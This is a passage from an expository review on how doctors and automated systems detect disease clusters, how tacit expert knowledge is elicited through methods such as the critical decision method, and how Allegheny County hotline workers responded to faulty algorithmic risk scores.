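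Accounts differ on how much her warning contributed. In a note CDC published with the report in 1996, James Curran, who had coordinated the task force, wrote that the agency's scientists were already concerned about the New York requests when they learned of the Los Angeles cases. In an interview for CDC, a colleague named Jaffe recalled that after hearing about those cases, he and others asked the drug service to review its requests, and the review turned up a few more. Both accounts could be accurate, and either way the requests gave CDC evidence from a second city, independent of the Los Angeles doctors.

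Some experts were not convinced by the first five cases. In *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career*, the immunologist Anthony Fauci recalled thinking they were "a fluke", possibly caused by a drug the men had taken. He changed his mind a month later, when a second report, CDC's *Kaposi's Sarcoma and Pneumocystis Pneumonia Among Homosexual Men* (1981), described 26 men from Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York and listed ten more cases of the pneumonia in California. Fauci's caution was understandable, but the first five cases were already much stronger evidence than five cases of an ordinary complaint, because almost no cases were expected among men with healthy immune systems.

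### How much four cases can show

The doctor's four cases are harder to interpret because she normally sees a few cases like them each year. If the cases are independent and average 0.5 a month, the number in a given month follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. The probability of exactly *k* cases is

P(*k*) = e^(−0.5) × 0.5^*k* / *k*!

This gives probabilities of 0.6065 for no cases, 0.3033 for one, 0.0758 for two and 0.0126 for three. These add up to 0.99825, which leaves about 0.00175 for four or more.

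The probability of seeing four or more cases if nothing is wrong is 0.00175. That is different from the probability that something is wrong given that the doctor has seen four, so she can't conclude from this figure alone that the well is almost certainly to blame. Among 1,000 such clinics, about 1.75 will have four or more cases by chance every month, or 21 over a year, and each cluster will look extraordinary to the doctor who sees it in her own clinic.

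To find the probability of a real source, she also needs to know how common real sources are. Suppose a source such as a contaminated well is present in one in 1,000 clinic-months (a clinic-month is one clinic during one month) and raises the average from 0.5 cases to 4. The chance of four or more cases in those months is about 57 per cent. The table shows what would happen over a million clinic-months.

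| | Real source | No source | Share with a real source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clinic-months | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Four or more cases | 567 | 1,750 | 24% |
| Four or more cases, all from one well | 567 | 88 | 87% |

Four cases raise the probability of a real source from 0.1 per cent to about 24 per cent, so chance is still the more likely explanation. The last row adds the doctor's local knowledge that the patients share a well. It assumes that patients always share a well when the source is real and do so 5 per cent of the time when it is not. This makes a shared well 20 times more likely under a real source and raises the probability of one to about 87 per cent. In the table, 433 of the 1,000 real sources produce fewer than four cases in the month, so a doctor who waits for four will miss them.

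The strength of the clue depends on how many people use the well. If slightly under half of the clinic's patients drink from it, four unrelated patients will all have done so about 5 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent drink from it, this will happen 41 per cent of the time, and the probability of a real source rises only to about 44 per cent. The doctor also has to consider which other coincidences might have made her just as suspicious, such as all four patients having been to the same wedding or bought food from the same stall. If there are ten such possibilities, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of arising by coincidence, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them will.

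In *Integrated cluster- and case-based surveillance for detecting stage III zoonotic pathogens*, Naser, Hossain and colleagues (2014) measured how much links between patients helped to detect Nipah virus in Bangladesh. People there catch the virus mainly by drinking raw date palm sap that bats have contaminated. It killed 87 per cent of the patients identified between 2001 and 2007. From 2006 to 2011, doctors at ten hospitals listed 5,887 patients with signs of brain inflammation and asked them or their families about similar illnesses nearby. Villagers usually knew about major events in other households, which helped the team find patients who had never reached a hospital. The doctors counted two or more cases as a cluster if the patients lived within 30 minutes' walk and fell ill within three weeks of one another.

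Naser and colleagues found 62 clusters of patients, 10 of which included Nipah cases. Investigators looked for links between the patients, such as family ties, contact with a sick person, or drinking the same sap. They found links in 9 of the 10 Nipah clusters but only 3 of the 52 others, so a link was about 16 times as likely in a Nipah cluster. Nipah was present in 16 per cent of all clusters and 75 per cent of those with a link. Of 43 pairs of patients with no link, 42 showed no evidence of the virus. The numbers are small, and because the team did not look for other causes, some of the remaining clusters may have had a different common source. Looking only at clusters also misses people who fall ill alone. When three of the hospitals tested patients individually during the Nipah season, they found another 23 isolated cases.

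The rural doctor does not have to be sure before she acts. A 24 per cent chance that a well is contaminated is enough to justify testing the water, but not telling the village that the well has made people ill.

### False clusters

In *Spatial Epidemiology*, a review of research on the geography of disease, Elliott and Wartenberg (2004) explain why many reported clusters turn out to be false alarms. Reports often come from residents, doctors or journalists who have noticed many cases in one place. People in places with few cases have nothing to report, so the authorities hear only about the extremes. Elliott and Wartenberg compare this to running many statistical tests and reporting only the striking results. A standard significance test does not account for that selection, so even a "significant" cluster may easily be due to chance.

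A doctor can make many such comparisons without realising it. Suppose she would be surprised to see four cases in a month of any one of fifty complaints, each of which averages 0.5 cases a month. She would see about one such group a year by chance.

People can also exaggerate a cluster by drawing its boundary after they have seen the cases. Suppose a village of 1,000 people has four cases where 0.5 would be normal, which is eight times the usual rate. If all four patients live on one street with 100 residents, someone who counts only that street would expect 0.05 cases and report 80 times the usual rate. Elliott and Wartenberg call this boundary shrinkage. Counting only the street would be fair if someone had suspected it before anyone fell ill.

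An error in the population figure can have the same effect. In Dalgety Bay in Scotland, researchers overestimated the risk of cancer because the population had grown rapidly since the census they relied on. A doctor may know about a new housing estate before the statisticians do, so local knowledge can also help dismiss a cluster.

Investigations of suspected cancer clusters have a poor record. Elliott and Wartenberg conclude that local concerns about a disease cluster do not usually lead to a formal study or any new understanding of its cause, though this is a general judgment, not a measured success rate. They cite a proposal that authorities should investigate individual reports only if there are at least five cases and the risk is at least 20 times normal. The clinic's four cases, at eight times the normal rate, would fail both tests. But that proposal makes more sense for cancer, which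 may result from exposures many years earlier in places where the patients no longer live. If the doctor suspects a well, a laboratory can test the water now, and waiting for a fifth case could let someone else fall ill.

Geographic patterns do sometimes lead researchers to a cause. In the 1970s, American researchers published the first national cancer maps. These systematic maps showed an excess of mouth and throat cancer among women in one region. Other researchers then compared individual women with and without the disease and found that smokeless tobacco increased the risk.

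The best way to check a suspicious cluster is to look for the same pattern in new data. When people reported a leukaemia cluster near a television and radio transmitter at Sutton Coldfield in England, researchers studied cancer around transmitters across the country. In 1981, the second report on AIDS provided the same kind of check by describing new patients in other cities.

Doctors get little practice at telling real clusters from chance ones. In the example above, a clinic would see four or more cases of a given complaint in one month about once in 36 years, counting both kinds of cluster. That is too rare to meet Kahneman and Klein's condition of long practice with quick feedback. A regional health officer who received reports from 1,000 clinics would see about two such clusters a month and could find out how each one ended.

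### Clusters that doctors miss

Doctors also miss real clusters, especially when the patients go to different places. In early 1999, many visitors to a flower show in the Netherlands caught Legionnaires' disease, a severe form of pneumonia. *Syndromic Surveillance for Local Outbreaks of Lower-Respiratory Infections* (van den Wijngaard, van Asten and colleagues, 2010) reports that one hospital admitted ten patients with pneumonia between 7 and 11 March. By 11 March, six of them had been diagnosed with Legionnaires' disease, and hospitals and family doctors in the region received a warning. Investigators eventually found 188 cases, 21 of them fatal.

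Groeneveld, Dalhuijsen and colleagues (2017), in *ICARES*, point out that the detection came 14 days after the first patient entered hospital. By then, hospitals around the country had admitted another 70. The hospital with ten patients had enough cases to notice something odd, but a doctor elsewhere with one or two would have had little reason to connect them with cases at other hospitals. Pneumonia is common, and a doctor treating a single case may never ask whether the patient has been to a flower show.

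Specialists who are supposed to find outbreaks may not look for them. Werber, Evans and Thomas (2006), in *Identifying outbreaks of sexually transmitted infection*, surveyed doctors, microbiologists and epidemiologists in Wales. Routine statistics on these infections there were too coarse and too slow to reveal an outbreak, so detection depended almost entirely on the alertness of health professionals. Of the 26 survey respondents, 17 considered it important or very important to investigate outbreaks. But of the 24 who answered a question about searching their records for outbreaks, only 6 had done so in the past year and 15 had never done so.

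Seven of the clinic doctors said they had found at least one outbreak, but three had never told the public health authorities. Those three thought it was enough for clinic staff to trace and treat patients' sexual partners. Almost half of all respondents thought that clinics should not, or were not allowed to, share personal information during an outbreak, although the law permitted it. In the previous five years, only one outbreak in Wales had led to a full investigation by a multidisciplinary team. The survey was small and relied on self-reports, so it cannot show how many outbreaks respondents missed. It suggests that a clinician may have all the evidence of an outbreak without putting it together, or may recognise an outbreak but not report it.

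Dutch law requires doctors to report unusual clusters of infectious disease that could seriously threaten public health. But Groeneveld and colleagues found the criteria vague and wrote that doctors hardly ever report such clusters.

### How automated detection works

Automated systems can compare cases from many clinics every day, even when no doctor has become suspicious. Older systems count cases in categories people chose beforehand. Van den Wijngaard and colleagues tested whether this approach could catch local outbreaks, using 290,762 Dutch hospital admissions for lower respiratory infections between 1999 and 2006. They used a space-time scan, a program that draws circles of many sizes on a map. For periods of different lengths, it compares the number of cases inside each circle with the number expected from the overall pattern. Researchers therefore don't have to choose a street or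 a week after seeing the cases, and the program adjusts its significance threshold for the many circles it tries.

If run daily, the scan would have flagged the 1999 Legionnaires' outbreak two days before the national alarm, but a second outbreak, in Amsterdam in 2006, three days after the alarm. The researchers used diagnoses from completed hospital records, which a live system would not have, and assumed that doctors could have assigned the same broad category on the day of admission.

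A weekly version of the scan found 35 clusters over the whole period, about five a year. Two were the known Legionnaires' outbreaks, and 21 coincided with influenza or respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common infection in young children. One came from a clerical error that had registered a single patient under 28 identifiers. The other 11 had no clear explanation. At the threshold the researchers used, chance should produce about one cluster a year, so it could account for several of the 11. When they raised the threshold to one expected chance cluster every five years, six unexplained clusters remained, more than chance would explain. Some of these may have been outbreaks that nobody noticed at the time.

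Groeneveld and colleagues tested a live system, the Integrated Crisis Alert and Response System (ICARES), in the Leiden and The Hague region from October 2013 to October 2015. Every night it collected the diagnostic codes that family doctors and one hospital had entered for respiratory infections, hepatitis, and infections of the brain and its lining. It compared the past seven days with the same period in earlier data on a dashboard that staff could check in under a minute. A count more than three standard deviations above average called for investigation.

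ICARES produced eight alerts in two years, and two proved to be real clusters. One was an unusually long and severe influenza season. The other began with eight reports of brain infection in a week. Three of these belonged to the same viral outbreak, including two from one household. Coding problems contributed to three of the six false alarms, and another came from two unrelated infections with the bacterium *Listeria*. The team also dismissed two smaller peaks without investigating them fully. The number of alerts was manageable, but ICARES covered only about 11 per cent of family doctors' patients in the Leiden area, and the team could not tell how many clusters it had missed.

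A system that counts codes cannot easily find a disease that has no code. Homburg, Danoe and colleagues (2025), in *AI-driven early infectious disease detection in Dutch primary care*, developed ERNIE (Early Recognition using Neural Information Encoding) to search doctors' written notes for unusual groups without being told which disease to look for. They used 446,354 consultations about possible infections from the northern Netherlands, and for each test they trained the system on consultations from before the test period. ERNIE works in four steps:

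1. A Dutch language model turns each note into a list of numbers, so that notes with similar meanings have similar numbers. The system also takes in the diagnostic code, the patient's age group and the month.
2. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, learns what routine consultations look like. It reconstructs unusual ones less accurately. ERNIE flags a consultation if its error is larger than 90 per cent of the errors in the training data.
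3. A clustering program groups flagged consultations with similar text and patient ages. It treats groups of fewer than five as noise.
4. ERNIE picks out words that are common in a group but rare elsewhere, and displays them with the patients' ages, sexes and postal areas.

With the 90 per cent cut-off, about one in ten of the training consultations would count as unusual. Most flagged consultations are therefore probably harmless, and the system relies on the third step to find the ones that belong together.

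ERNIE found 32 clusters in the data for January and February 2020. One contained eight consultations with the keywords "metallic flavour", "cough", "headache" and "infection". The Netherlands confirmed its first case of COVID-19 on 27 February, and doctors later learned that the disease could alter patients' sense of taste. The eight patients may have had COVID-19, but the notes alone are not enough to confirm it. Homburg and colleagues already knew what to look for when they selected this cluster. An official at the time would have received almost four clusters a week and had no obvious reason to choose that one. In the March data, after the epidemic had begun, ERNIE found a cluster of 498 consultations, but by then doctors were already writing "corona" in their notes.

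Other tests were more encouraging. ERNIE found three clusters of young children with respiratory symptoms in July 2021, during an unusual summer surge of RSV, and it found similar clusters in data from two other parts of the country. It found no clusters for July 2022, when the region had no known outbreaks, but one month is not enough to estimate how many false alarms it would produce over several years.

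The researchers also tested ERNIE on a disease that was new to its data. A family doctor wrote 30 fictional consultations about patients with symptoms of West Nile virus, which mosquitoes spread, and the team mixed them into the records for February 2020. ERNIE flagged 29 of them and placed 27 in a single cluster with six other consultations. This is a good result, but one doctor wrote all the notes with the same disease in mind, so they may resemble each other more than notes by 30 different doctors would.

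All these tests used old records, so nobody yet knows whether ERNIE would help health officials act sooner. Homburg and colleagues say that clinical and epidemiological experts would still have to work out what each cluster means, and that some doctors write in shorthand or leave out relevant symptoms. "Metallic flavour" could become a keyword only because doctors had written down a detail that might have seemed trivial.

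ERNIE would probably miss the four patients at the rural clinic. Their complaints are ordinary, so the autoencoder might not flag them, and four is below the minimum size for a cluster. ERNIE groups consultations by text and age, so it would only have information about the well if the doctor had mentioned it in her notes. A regional system could help her by showing whether other clinics are seeing the same complaint. Her knowledge of where people get their drinking water could help the system's operators decide which clusters to investigate first.

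## How is tacit knowledge drawn out of experts and put to use?

A system like ERNIE depends on what doctors put in their notes, but experienced people notice a great deal that they never write down. One way to learn about it is to ask them. Engineers did this in the 1970s and 1980s to build expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying a large set of if-then rules. An engineer would ask a doctor or a geologist how she made her decisions and turn the answers into rules. The program would then go wrong on cases the specialist found easy, because she had been applying conditions she never mentioned. Finding and repairing these gaps took so long that Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the field, called knowledge acquisition its bottleneck.

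### What experts leave out

People who have practised a task for years stop attending to many of its steps and tend to skip them when explaining it. In a study published in 2014, Maura Sullivan and colleagues at the University of Southern California filmed three surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. They compared the lessons with a reference list of 46 steps. On average, the surgeons left out about half of the actions and almost three-quarters of the decisions. In later interviews about the same operation, they described 44 per cent of the steps unprompted and 66 per cent when asked structured questions. The sample was very small. The reference list also came from interviews with surgeons, so it lacks any step that all of them forgot, and the real gaps may be larger.

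Doctors also say they leave much of their reasoning out of their notes. Yi, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning in the Age of AI*, surveyed 39 physicians and interviewed four. On a scale from 1 to 5, the physicians rated their reliance on intuition at 3.62 on average. They scored 3.21 on an index that combined how much of their reasoning they consciously put into words with how much they wrote down. Several commented that notes usually contain conclusions but little of the reasoning behind them. One senior lung specialist described becoming concerned about patients from their appearance, pacing and breathing effort before being able to explain why. These are the physicians' own impressions, and the researchers did not compare any notes with what the doctors had seen.

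Software that drafts notes may make the record even less complete, and a model trained on those notes would be trained on another program's summary. Of the 39 physicians, 24 had used such software at least occasionally, and they rated how well the drafts matched their own reasoning at 2.54 out of 5. They complained that the drafts left out uncertainty and the order of events.

### The critical decision method

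To get around the problem, Gary Klein asked experts about one real event instead of asking for their rules. According to *Critical Decision Method*, a short page on his website, he developed the technique in 1988 with Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco, during the research on fire commanders that also produced the recognition-primed decision model. Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor published an account of it in 1989. The interviewer goes through the same event several times, asking for something different each time.

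Suppose a surgical nurse is uneasy about a man on the second day after his bowel operation, although his vital signs are normal. He turns out to have a leak where the surgeon joined the bowel, and an interviewer wants to find out what the nurse had noticed.

1. **Choosing an incident.** The interviewer asks for a case in which the nurse's experience made a difference, since a routine case would probably produce a textbook answer. She picks this patient and tells the whole story without interruption.
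2. **Building the timeline.** They go back over the story and put it in order. At ten past seven she said good morning to him, at twenty to eight she saw the untouched breakfast, at a quarter past eight she took his vital signs, and at nine she rang the surgeon. They mark each point at which her view of him changed or she could have acted differently.
3. **Probing for cues.** At each of these points the interviewer asks what she could see, hear or smell, what she expected to happen next, and whether he reminded her of another patient. When she says that he looked bad, the interviewer asks what about him looked bad. She may now recall that he was lying with his knees drawn up and held his belly when he turned over.
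4. **Asking what a novice would have missed.** The interviewer asks whether a nurse in her first month would have noticed the knees, and whether she herself would still have rung the surgeon if he had eaten his breakfast. Her answers help to separate the cues that changed her decision from those that were merely there.

The interview produces a hypothesis about how the nurse decided. Kahneman and Klein warn that researchers cannot expect people to explain accurately why they made a decision, and they treat these interviews as a basis for inference. The nurse also knows by the time of the interview that the man had a leak, so she may remember the signs that fit and forget the others. To find out whether drawn-up knees are a useful sign, someone would have to record how patients lie and then see which of them develop leaks.

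### What the neonatal nurses had noticed

The best-known use of the method is Crandall and Getchell-Reiter's 1993 study of the neonatal nurses who recognised infections early. According to a later review by Richard Clark and colleagues, they worked with 17 nurses who had an average of 13 years' experience. The nurses first described in general terms how they recognised an infection, but these descriptions were incomplete and partly inaccurate. The researchers then went through the cases of specific babies with them. The nurses turned out to have used 70 cues, 25 of which did not appear in the medical research or training literature of the time.

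A few of the cues were the opposite of the signs in adults. In his 1998 book *Sources of Power*, Klein wrote that adults with an infection tend to become more irritable, but premature babies become less so. If a baby that has always cried when lifted onto the scales stays quiet one day, an experienced nurse takes that as a warning. Klein added that the nurses usually responded to several faint signs together rather than to a single one.

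Kahneman and Klein report that a follow-up study confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital, and that its researchers then wrote a training programme for new nurses, which spread widely. Because the findings agreed across hospitals, the cues are unlikely to be just one unit's beliefs. However, the interviews covered only babies who were ill, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a quiet baby is merely tired.

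A separate study partly addressed this. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, interviewed 19 nurses from neonatal intensive care units in three hospitals about necrotising enterocolitis, an infection that kills part of the bowel and is fatal in 20 to 40 per cent of cases. Its early signs are hard to interpret because nearly every baby on such a unit shows some of them at some point. She asked the nurses for a case in which they had correctly suspected the disease, but also for one in which they had suspected it wrongly and one in which they had missed it.

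Militello divided the stories wherever a nurse's assessment of the baby had changed, which gave 117 stages, and coded the cues and the level of concern at each. Two people coded a sample of 24 stages independently. They agreed well on the cues and the level of concern (a kappa of about 0.81 for both, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) but only moderately on what the nurses had done (0.50). From the coded stories she drew up three generalisations:

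- When one or two early bowel signs appear, such as a swelling belly, undigested milk in the stomach or hidden blood in the stool, the nurse begins to suspect the disease and watches for more.
- When two or more early bowel signs occur together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or more frequent pauses in breathing, she usually tells a doctor or the nurse in charge, so that staff can stop feeding the baby and examine it.
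- When any late sign appears, such as a hard or discoloured belly or visible blood in the stool, she calls a doctor at once.

Nursing textbooks already listed the common signs, but often didn't separate early signs from late ones. The interviews added the order in which signs appear and the combinations that matter. A programmer could quickly turn the three statements into an alert, but the statements leave out another habit Militello found. When a sign looked abnormal, experienced nurses first searched the baby's chart for a harmless explanation.

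She was surprised to find few differences between the 14 highly experienced nurses and the 5 less experienced ones. All five had nursed for at least two years, and she suggested that this might be long enough to learn the strategies. Both groups may also have been able to name the same signs but differed in how early they spotted them on a real baby, which an interview would not show. She asked about false alarms and misses but did not report which cues were more common in one kind of case than another, so the accuracy of the three generalisations remained unknown.

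*The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing* reports a literature search that found only eight nursing studies using the method, described in 11 articles. Five of the eight examined the cues nurses rely on.

### Thinking aloud, comparing cases and watching people work

Another elicitation method is the think-aloud protocol, in which the nurse says what she is thinking while she assesses the patient. The researcher learns the order in which she looks at things and which explanations she considers and drops. She does not yet know what is wrong with the patient, so hindsight cannot shape her account. But people can only voice thoughts they are aware of, and recognition is often too fast for that. She may say only that he doesn't look right, and an interviewer would start probing at that point.

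Paired-case comparison can reveal which cues an expert uses without requiring her to explain anything. The researcher shows her descriptions of two patients and asks which one worries her more. If the descriptions differ only in whether the patient has eaten, her choice shows whether eating matters to her, even if she would never have named it. With enough pairs, the researcher can estimate how much weight she gives to each cue. But the researcher has to write the descriptions, and a cue that nobody thought to include cannot affect her answers.

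A related statistical method has produced one of the best-supported results in the field. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians judged whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from a profile of 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. Without asking the clinicians how they made their judgments, Goldberg fitted an equation for each one that predicted those judgments from the 11 scores. On new cases, the equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. An equation applies the same weights every time, whereas people judge the same case differently on different days.

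His clinicians saw only the 11 scores, however, so they had no unrecorded information to contribute. On a ward, an equation fitted to predict a nurse's decisions from the chart alone would average out her responses to a patient's posture as if they were random error. This makes her judgments more consistent but discards the information that the chart lacks.

Observation can reveal what experts do not think worth mentioning. A researcher who follows the nurse for a shift may see her move the man to the bed opposite her desk, or learn that on this ward an untouched breakfast means little on days when the kitchen is late. But the researcher cannot see when she notices a sign and dismisses it. Baxter's *Using cognitive task analysis to facilitate the integration of decision support systems* describes a project that combined methods for this reason. The team was building FLORENCE, an expert system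 to advise on ventilator settings for newborn babies with breathing difficulties. Staff may reject a system that does not fit the way their unit works, so the researchers first studied how people worked on the unit and then used the critical decision method to analyse decisions.

### Asking only for the adjustment

All of these methods look for cues that someone can write down. When there is no time for that, or the expert cannot name the cue, an organisation can ask for her conclusion as a number. Usually it asks her what she thinks will happen. In a 2021 paper on eliciting human judgment for prediction algorithms, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong proposed asking instead how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast to account for what she knows and the algorithm does not use. They called this the private information adjustment.

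The expert in the first section's table forecast poorly because she handled the recorded information X so crudely. If someone had asked her only about the unrecorded information U, she would have answered 1 or −1, and adding her answer to the system's estimate would have given the exact outcome in all four cases.

A program could also have undone her mistake, since she made it every time, but real people are less consistent. Suppose that an expert makes one random error, *a*, when she weighs the recorded information and another, *b*, when she weighs what only she knows. Her two possible answers are then

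full forecast = X + U + *a* + *b*

adjustment = U + *b*

If we ignore the noise ε and assume that U, *a* and *b* are independent with variances of 1, 3 and 1, the system alone has an average squared error of 1, because it misses U entirely. If it receives her full forecast, it can subtract X, but U makes up only one-fifth of the variance of the remainder, so the best use of her answer reduces the error to 0.8. If it receives her adjustment instead, U makes up half of the variance, and the error falls to 0.5. The program learns from past cases how much of her adjustment to add to its own forecast, which in this example is half.

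The advantage comes entirely from *a*. An expert who handles the recorded information with perfect consistency gives equally useful answers to both questions. If *b* is very large, neither answer is much use. Ibrahim and colleagues proved results like these for simplified models, then ran experiments with students and paid online workers, whose forecasts followed the predicted pattern. The participants were not experienced professionals working in their own field, so the size of the benefit on a hospital ward is unknown.

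Danish nurses who add or subtract points on the Individual Early Warning Score are already making something close to a private information adjustment. To do this well, a nurse has to know what the score contains. If she adds two points because a patient is breathing fast, and the score already includes two points for his breathing rate, she counts the same fact twice. She can check what an early warning score includes on the chart, but few people could say which inputs a large machine learning model has already taken into account.

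### Inferring an expert's method from her work

Several recent proposals would replace expert interviews with software that learns from experts' ordinary work. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) describe an AI agent that at first only observes a professional. With her permission, it then drafts work for her and stores each correction as a record that one version was better than another. The agent uses these records to guide later drafts, and once there are enough, the developers can use them to retrain the underlying model.

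Weber and Taneja, of the company Pheo, tested parts of the design on a public collection of material about one professional method. They ran 40 to 60 prompts under each condition. One language model wrote the answers and another graded them from 0 to 1 on six qualities, including how well an answer fitted the expert's way of deciding and whether it offered a realistic next step. The average grade was 0.717 when the first model only looked up passages in the collection, and 0.957 when the material had first been turned into descriptions of the expert's method and style. The grades predate any human check, and the paper gives no confidence intervals or significance tests. At best, they show that another model rated the answers as similar to the expert's approach. The test did not measure whether the advice was correct or whether the agent had learned anything the expert could not have put in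 writing.

Observers can also infer only so much from watching an expert. Suppose a program logs the patients for whom the surgical nurse calls a doctor. So far she has called for every patient who was pale and not eating, and for no patient with neither sign. She may be responding to pallor, to loss of appetite, to either sign, or only to both together. All four rules fit the log equally well, but only two of them predict that she would call for a pale man who has just finished his breakfast.

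More signs make this much worse. Ten signs that can each be present or absent give 1,024 possible combinations. If the program has data on how she responds to 200 of them, each of the other 824 could still go either way, so 2 to the power of 824 different rules fit the data. Most of those rules are absurd, and a preference for simple ones helps, but the four rules about pallor and appetite are all simple. If she is actually reacting to the way the man is lying, and the log has no entry for posture, none of the candidate rules is right. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that many models are consistent with any finite set of observations, and they restrict their system to work that people do in text. A paired-case comparison can settle some of these questions by describing a pale man with a good appetite and asking the nurse what she would do.

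Another proposal is to record experts' suspicions as they arise. *Tacit Signal Infrastructure* (Yuan, 2026) calls for systems that collect the weak signals experts sense, keep them over long periods, and have experts review whether the system's interpretations are meaningful. This is a vision paper and reports no trial. The Mayo Clinic nurses tried part of the idea in a simpler form when they scored their worry. The signals Yuan has in mind, such as "coherence degradation" and "rhythm disruption", would be much harder to score. Without an outcome to check them against, a long record of hunches could preserve an expert's mistakes along with her skill.

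In *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, study how to give language models the constraints that govern work in a particular field. They start from outputs that professionals find wrong. Some constraints are already in regulations or marking guidelines. Others exist only in people's judgment, such as a teacher's sense of how much evidence shows that a pupil has understood a concept. In their design, the model produces an answer and the software checks it against the constraints collected so far. A person then reviews the answer, and if she finds a problem that no constraint covers, the team adds a constraint for it and runs the same case again.

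In one of Xu and colleagues' case studies, auditors in a public audit office worked with a model that predicted financial distress. This revealed inconsistencies in the office's own assessment criteria, which the office then refined. People often find it easier to object to a specific wrong answer than to list their standards in advance, which is also why the critical decision method begins with an incident. Xu and colleagues did the case studies to show that their approach can be applied in different fields, which is weaker evidence than a measured fall in errors. Their formal model also holds professional judgment fixed and allows only an organisation's own rules to change, although elsewhere in the paper they say that professional judgment evolves and that the constraints based on it need continual refinement.

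Once an expert has stated a cue, a model can use it as an input. A neonatal unit could add a box to its chart for whether a baby cried when a nurse lifted it onto the scales, and after enough infections a model could learn how strongly silence predicts infection. Nurses would then no longer need to point out that cue themselves. But if the unit later buys incubators with built-in scales, nurses will stop lifting babies to weigh them and the box will stay empty. They will have to learn how infected babies behave in the new incubators, and the chart will at first have no place to record that behavior.

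## Do practitioners catch wrong outputs in systems that are actually in use?

Interviews can show which cues experts use, but not whether those experts would correct a real system's errors. To study that, researchers need cases in which they know an output was wrong but the person making the decision did not. No agency could ethically give false risk scores deliberately to staff who handle reports of child abuse. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault gave such staff false scores, and the county let researchers study what happened.

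### The Allegheny hotline

When someone calls Allegheny County's hotline about possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to screen the report in for a social worker to investigate or screen it out. The worker hears the caller and can look up the family in county records, which hold hundreds of data items. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses those records into one score.

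The tool described in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses two models. One estimates the chance that the county will place a child outside the home, and the other estimates the chance that someone will report the child again. Both use administrative records, such as the family's earlier contact with child welfare, public benefits, the courts and mental health services, but not what the caller tells the worker. The tool converts each estimate into a number from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest number for any child in the report.

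If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool also marks the report as a "mandatory screen-in", though a worker can still screen it out with a supervisor's approval. Suppose a report concerns two sisters whose placement scores are 17 and 12 and whose scores for another report are 19 and 14. The worker sees a 19 but no flag, because neither placement score reaches 18.

### A fault that fed zeros into the model

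After the launch, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the inputs. The model might receive a count of zero for a family with three earlier reports, for example, and the tool would then show a different score than it would have with the right data. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the county did not fix the fault until February 2019, two and a half years after the launch, and that the call workers did not know about it.

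Researchers could later compare the score each worker had seen with one recalculated from corrected data. They treated the recalculated score as correct, though it could still be a poor estimate of the danger to a child. An error here therefore means that the score a worker saw differed from the one the model should have produced.

A second paper by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2022), gives counts for 10,946 reports between August 2016 and December 2017. It leaves out reports the law required the county to investigate, such as those alleging sexual abuse, because workers had no choice about whether to investigate them.

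| | Flag shown | No flag shown |
|---|---|---|
| Flag should have appeared | 891 | 1,958 |
| Flag should not have appeared | 41 | 8,056 |

The score was too low in 53 per cent of these reports, too high in 24 per cent and correct in 22 per cent, although most of the errors were small. More than two-thirds of the reports that should have had a flag had none, while only 41 reports had a flag by mistake. The fault therefore provides plenty of evidence about how workers responded to missing warnings, but very little about how they responded to false ones.

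### What the workers did

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, at displayed scores of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60 per cent of the reports whose correct score was higher and around 30 per cent of the others. If workers had simply followed the displayed score, these shares would have been the same. Among reports that should have had a flag, workers screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

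The investigations gave these decisions some support. After visiting a family, a social worker can accept it for services, which means the county opens a case. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers accepted more than half of those whose score was too low and 15 per cent of the others. But acceptance is another official's judgment, and nobody visited the families whose reports workers had screened out.

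Workers were less successful when the tool overstated the risk. They screened in 66 per cent of all flagged reports and 57 per cent of those with a mistaken flag. They therefore still followed most of the mistaken flags, and the difference between the two rates may be due to chance. If the 57 per cent came from about 41 reports, its margin of error would be roughly 15 percentage points either way, a range that includes 66 per cent. At scores below the top range, workers treated reports with inflated scores much like those with correct ones.

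### The second analysis

Fogliato and colleagues (2022) used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a decision while holding other factors constant. They compared reports with the same correct score, adjusting for the month, the call worker and the type of allegation. The table converts their results into odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no difference from reports with a correctly displayed score, and a ratio of 1.7 would raise a 50 per cent chance of investigation to about 63 per cent. The last column covers only investigated families, and its outcome is whether the county offered them services or reopened an earlier case.

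| Error in the display | Odds of investigation | Odds of services or a reopened case |
|---|---|---|
| Score too low | 1.70 | 2.76 |
| Score too low and flag missing | 1.36 | 3.13 |
| Score too high | 1.19 | 1.23 |
| Score too high and flag shown by mistake | 2.45 | 0.29 |

The first row is puzzling because, among reports with the same correct score, workers were more likely to investigate when the score they saw was too low. A falsely low score is very unlikely to have made them more worried. The likely explanation is that the fault did not affect cases at random. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from other facts about the case. A false zero changes an input only if the true value is not zero, so the fault probably had the greatest effect on families with long records. Those families may have been at higher risk than even the correct score suggested, in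 ways a worker could read in the file or hear on the phone.

Because the errors were not random, the data cannot show how much wrong scores influenced the workers. The data do show that workers did not follow scores blindly. But a worker who read the file, listened to the caller and never looked at the score would have produced much the same pattern without noticing any mistake.

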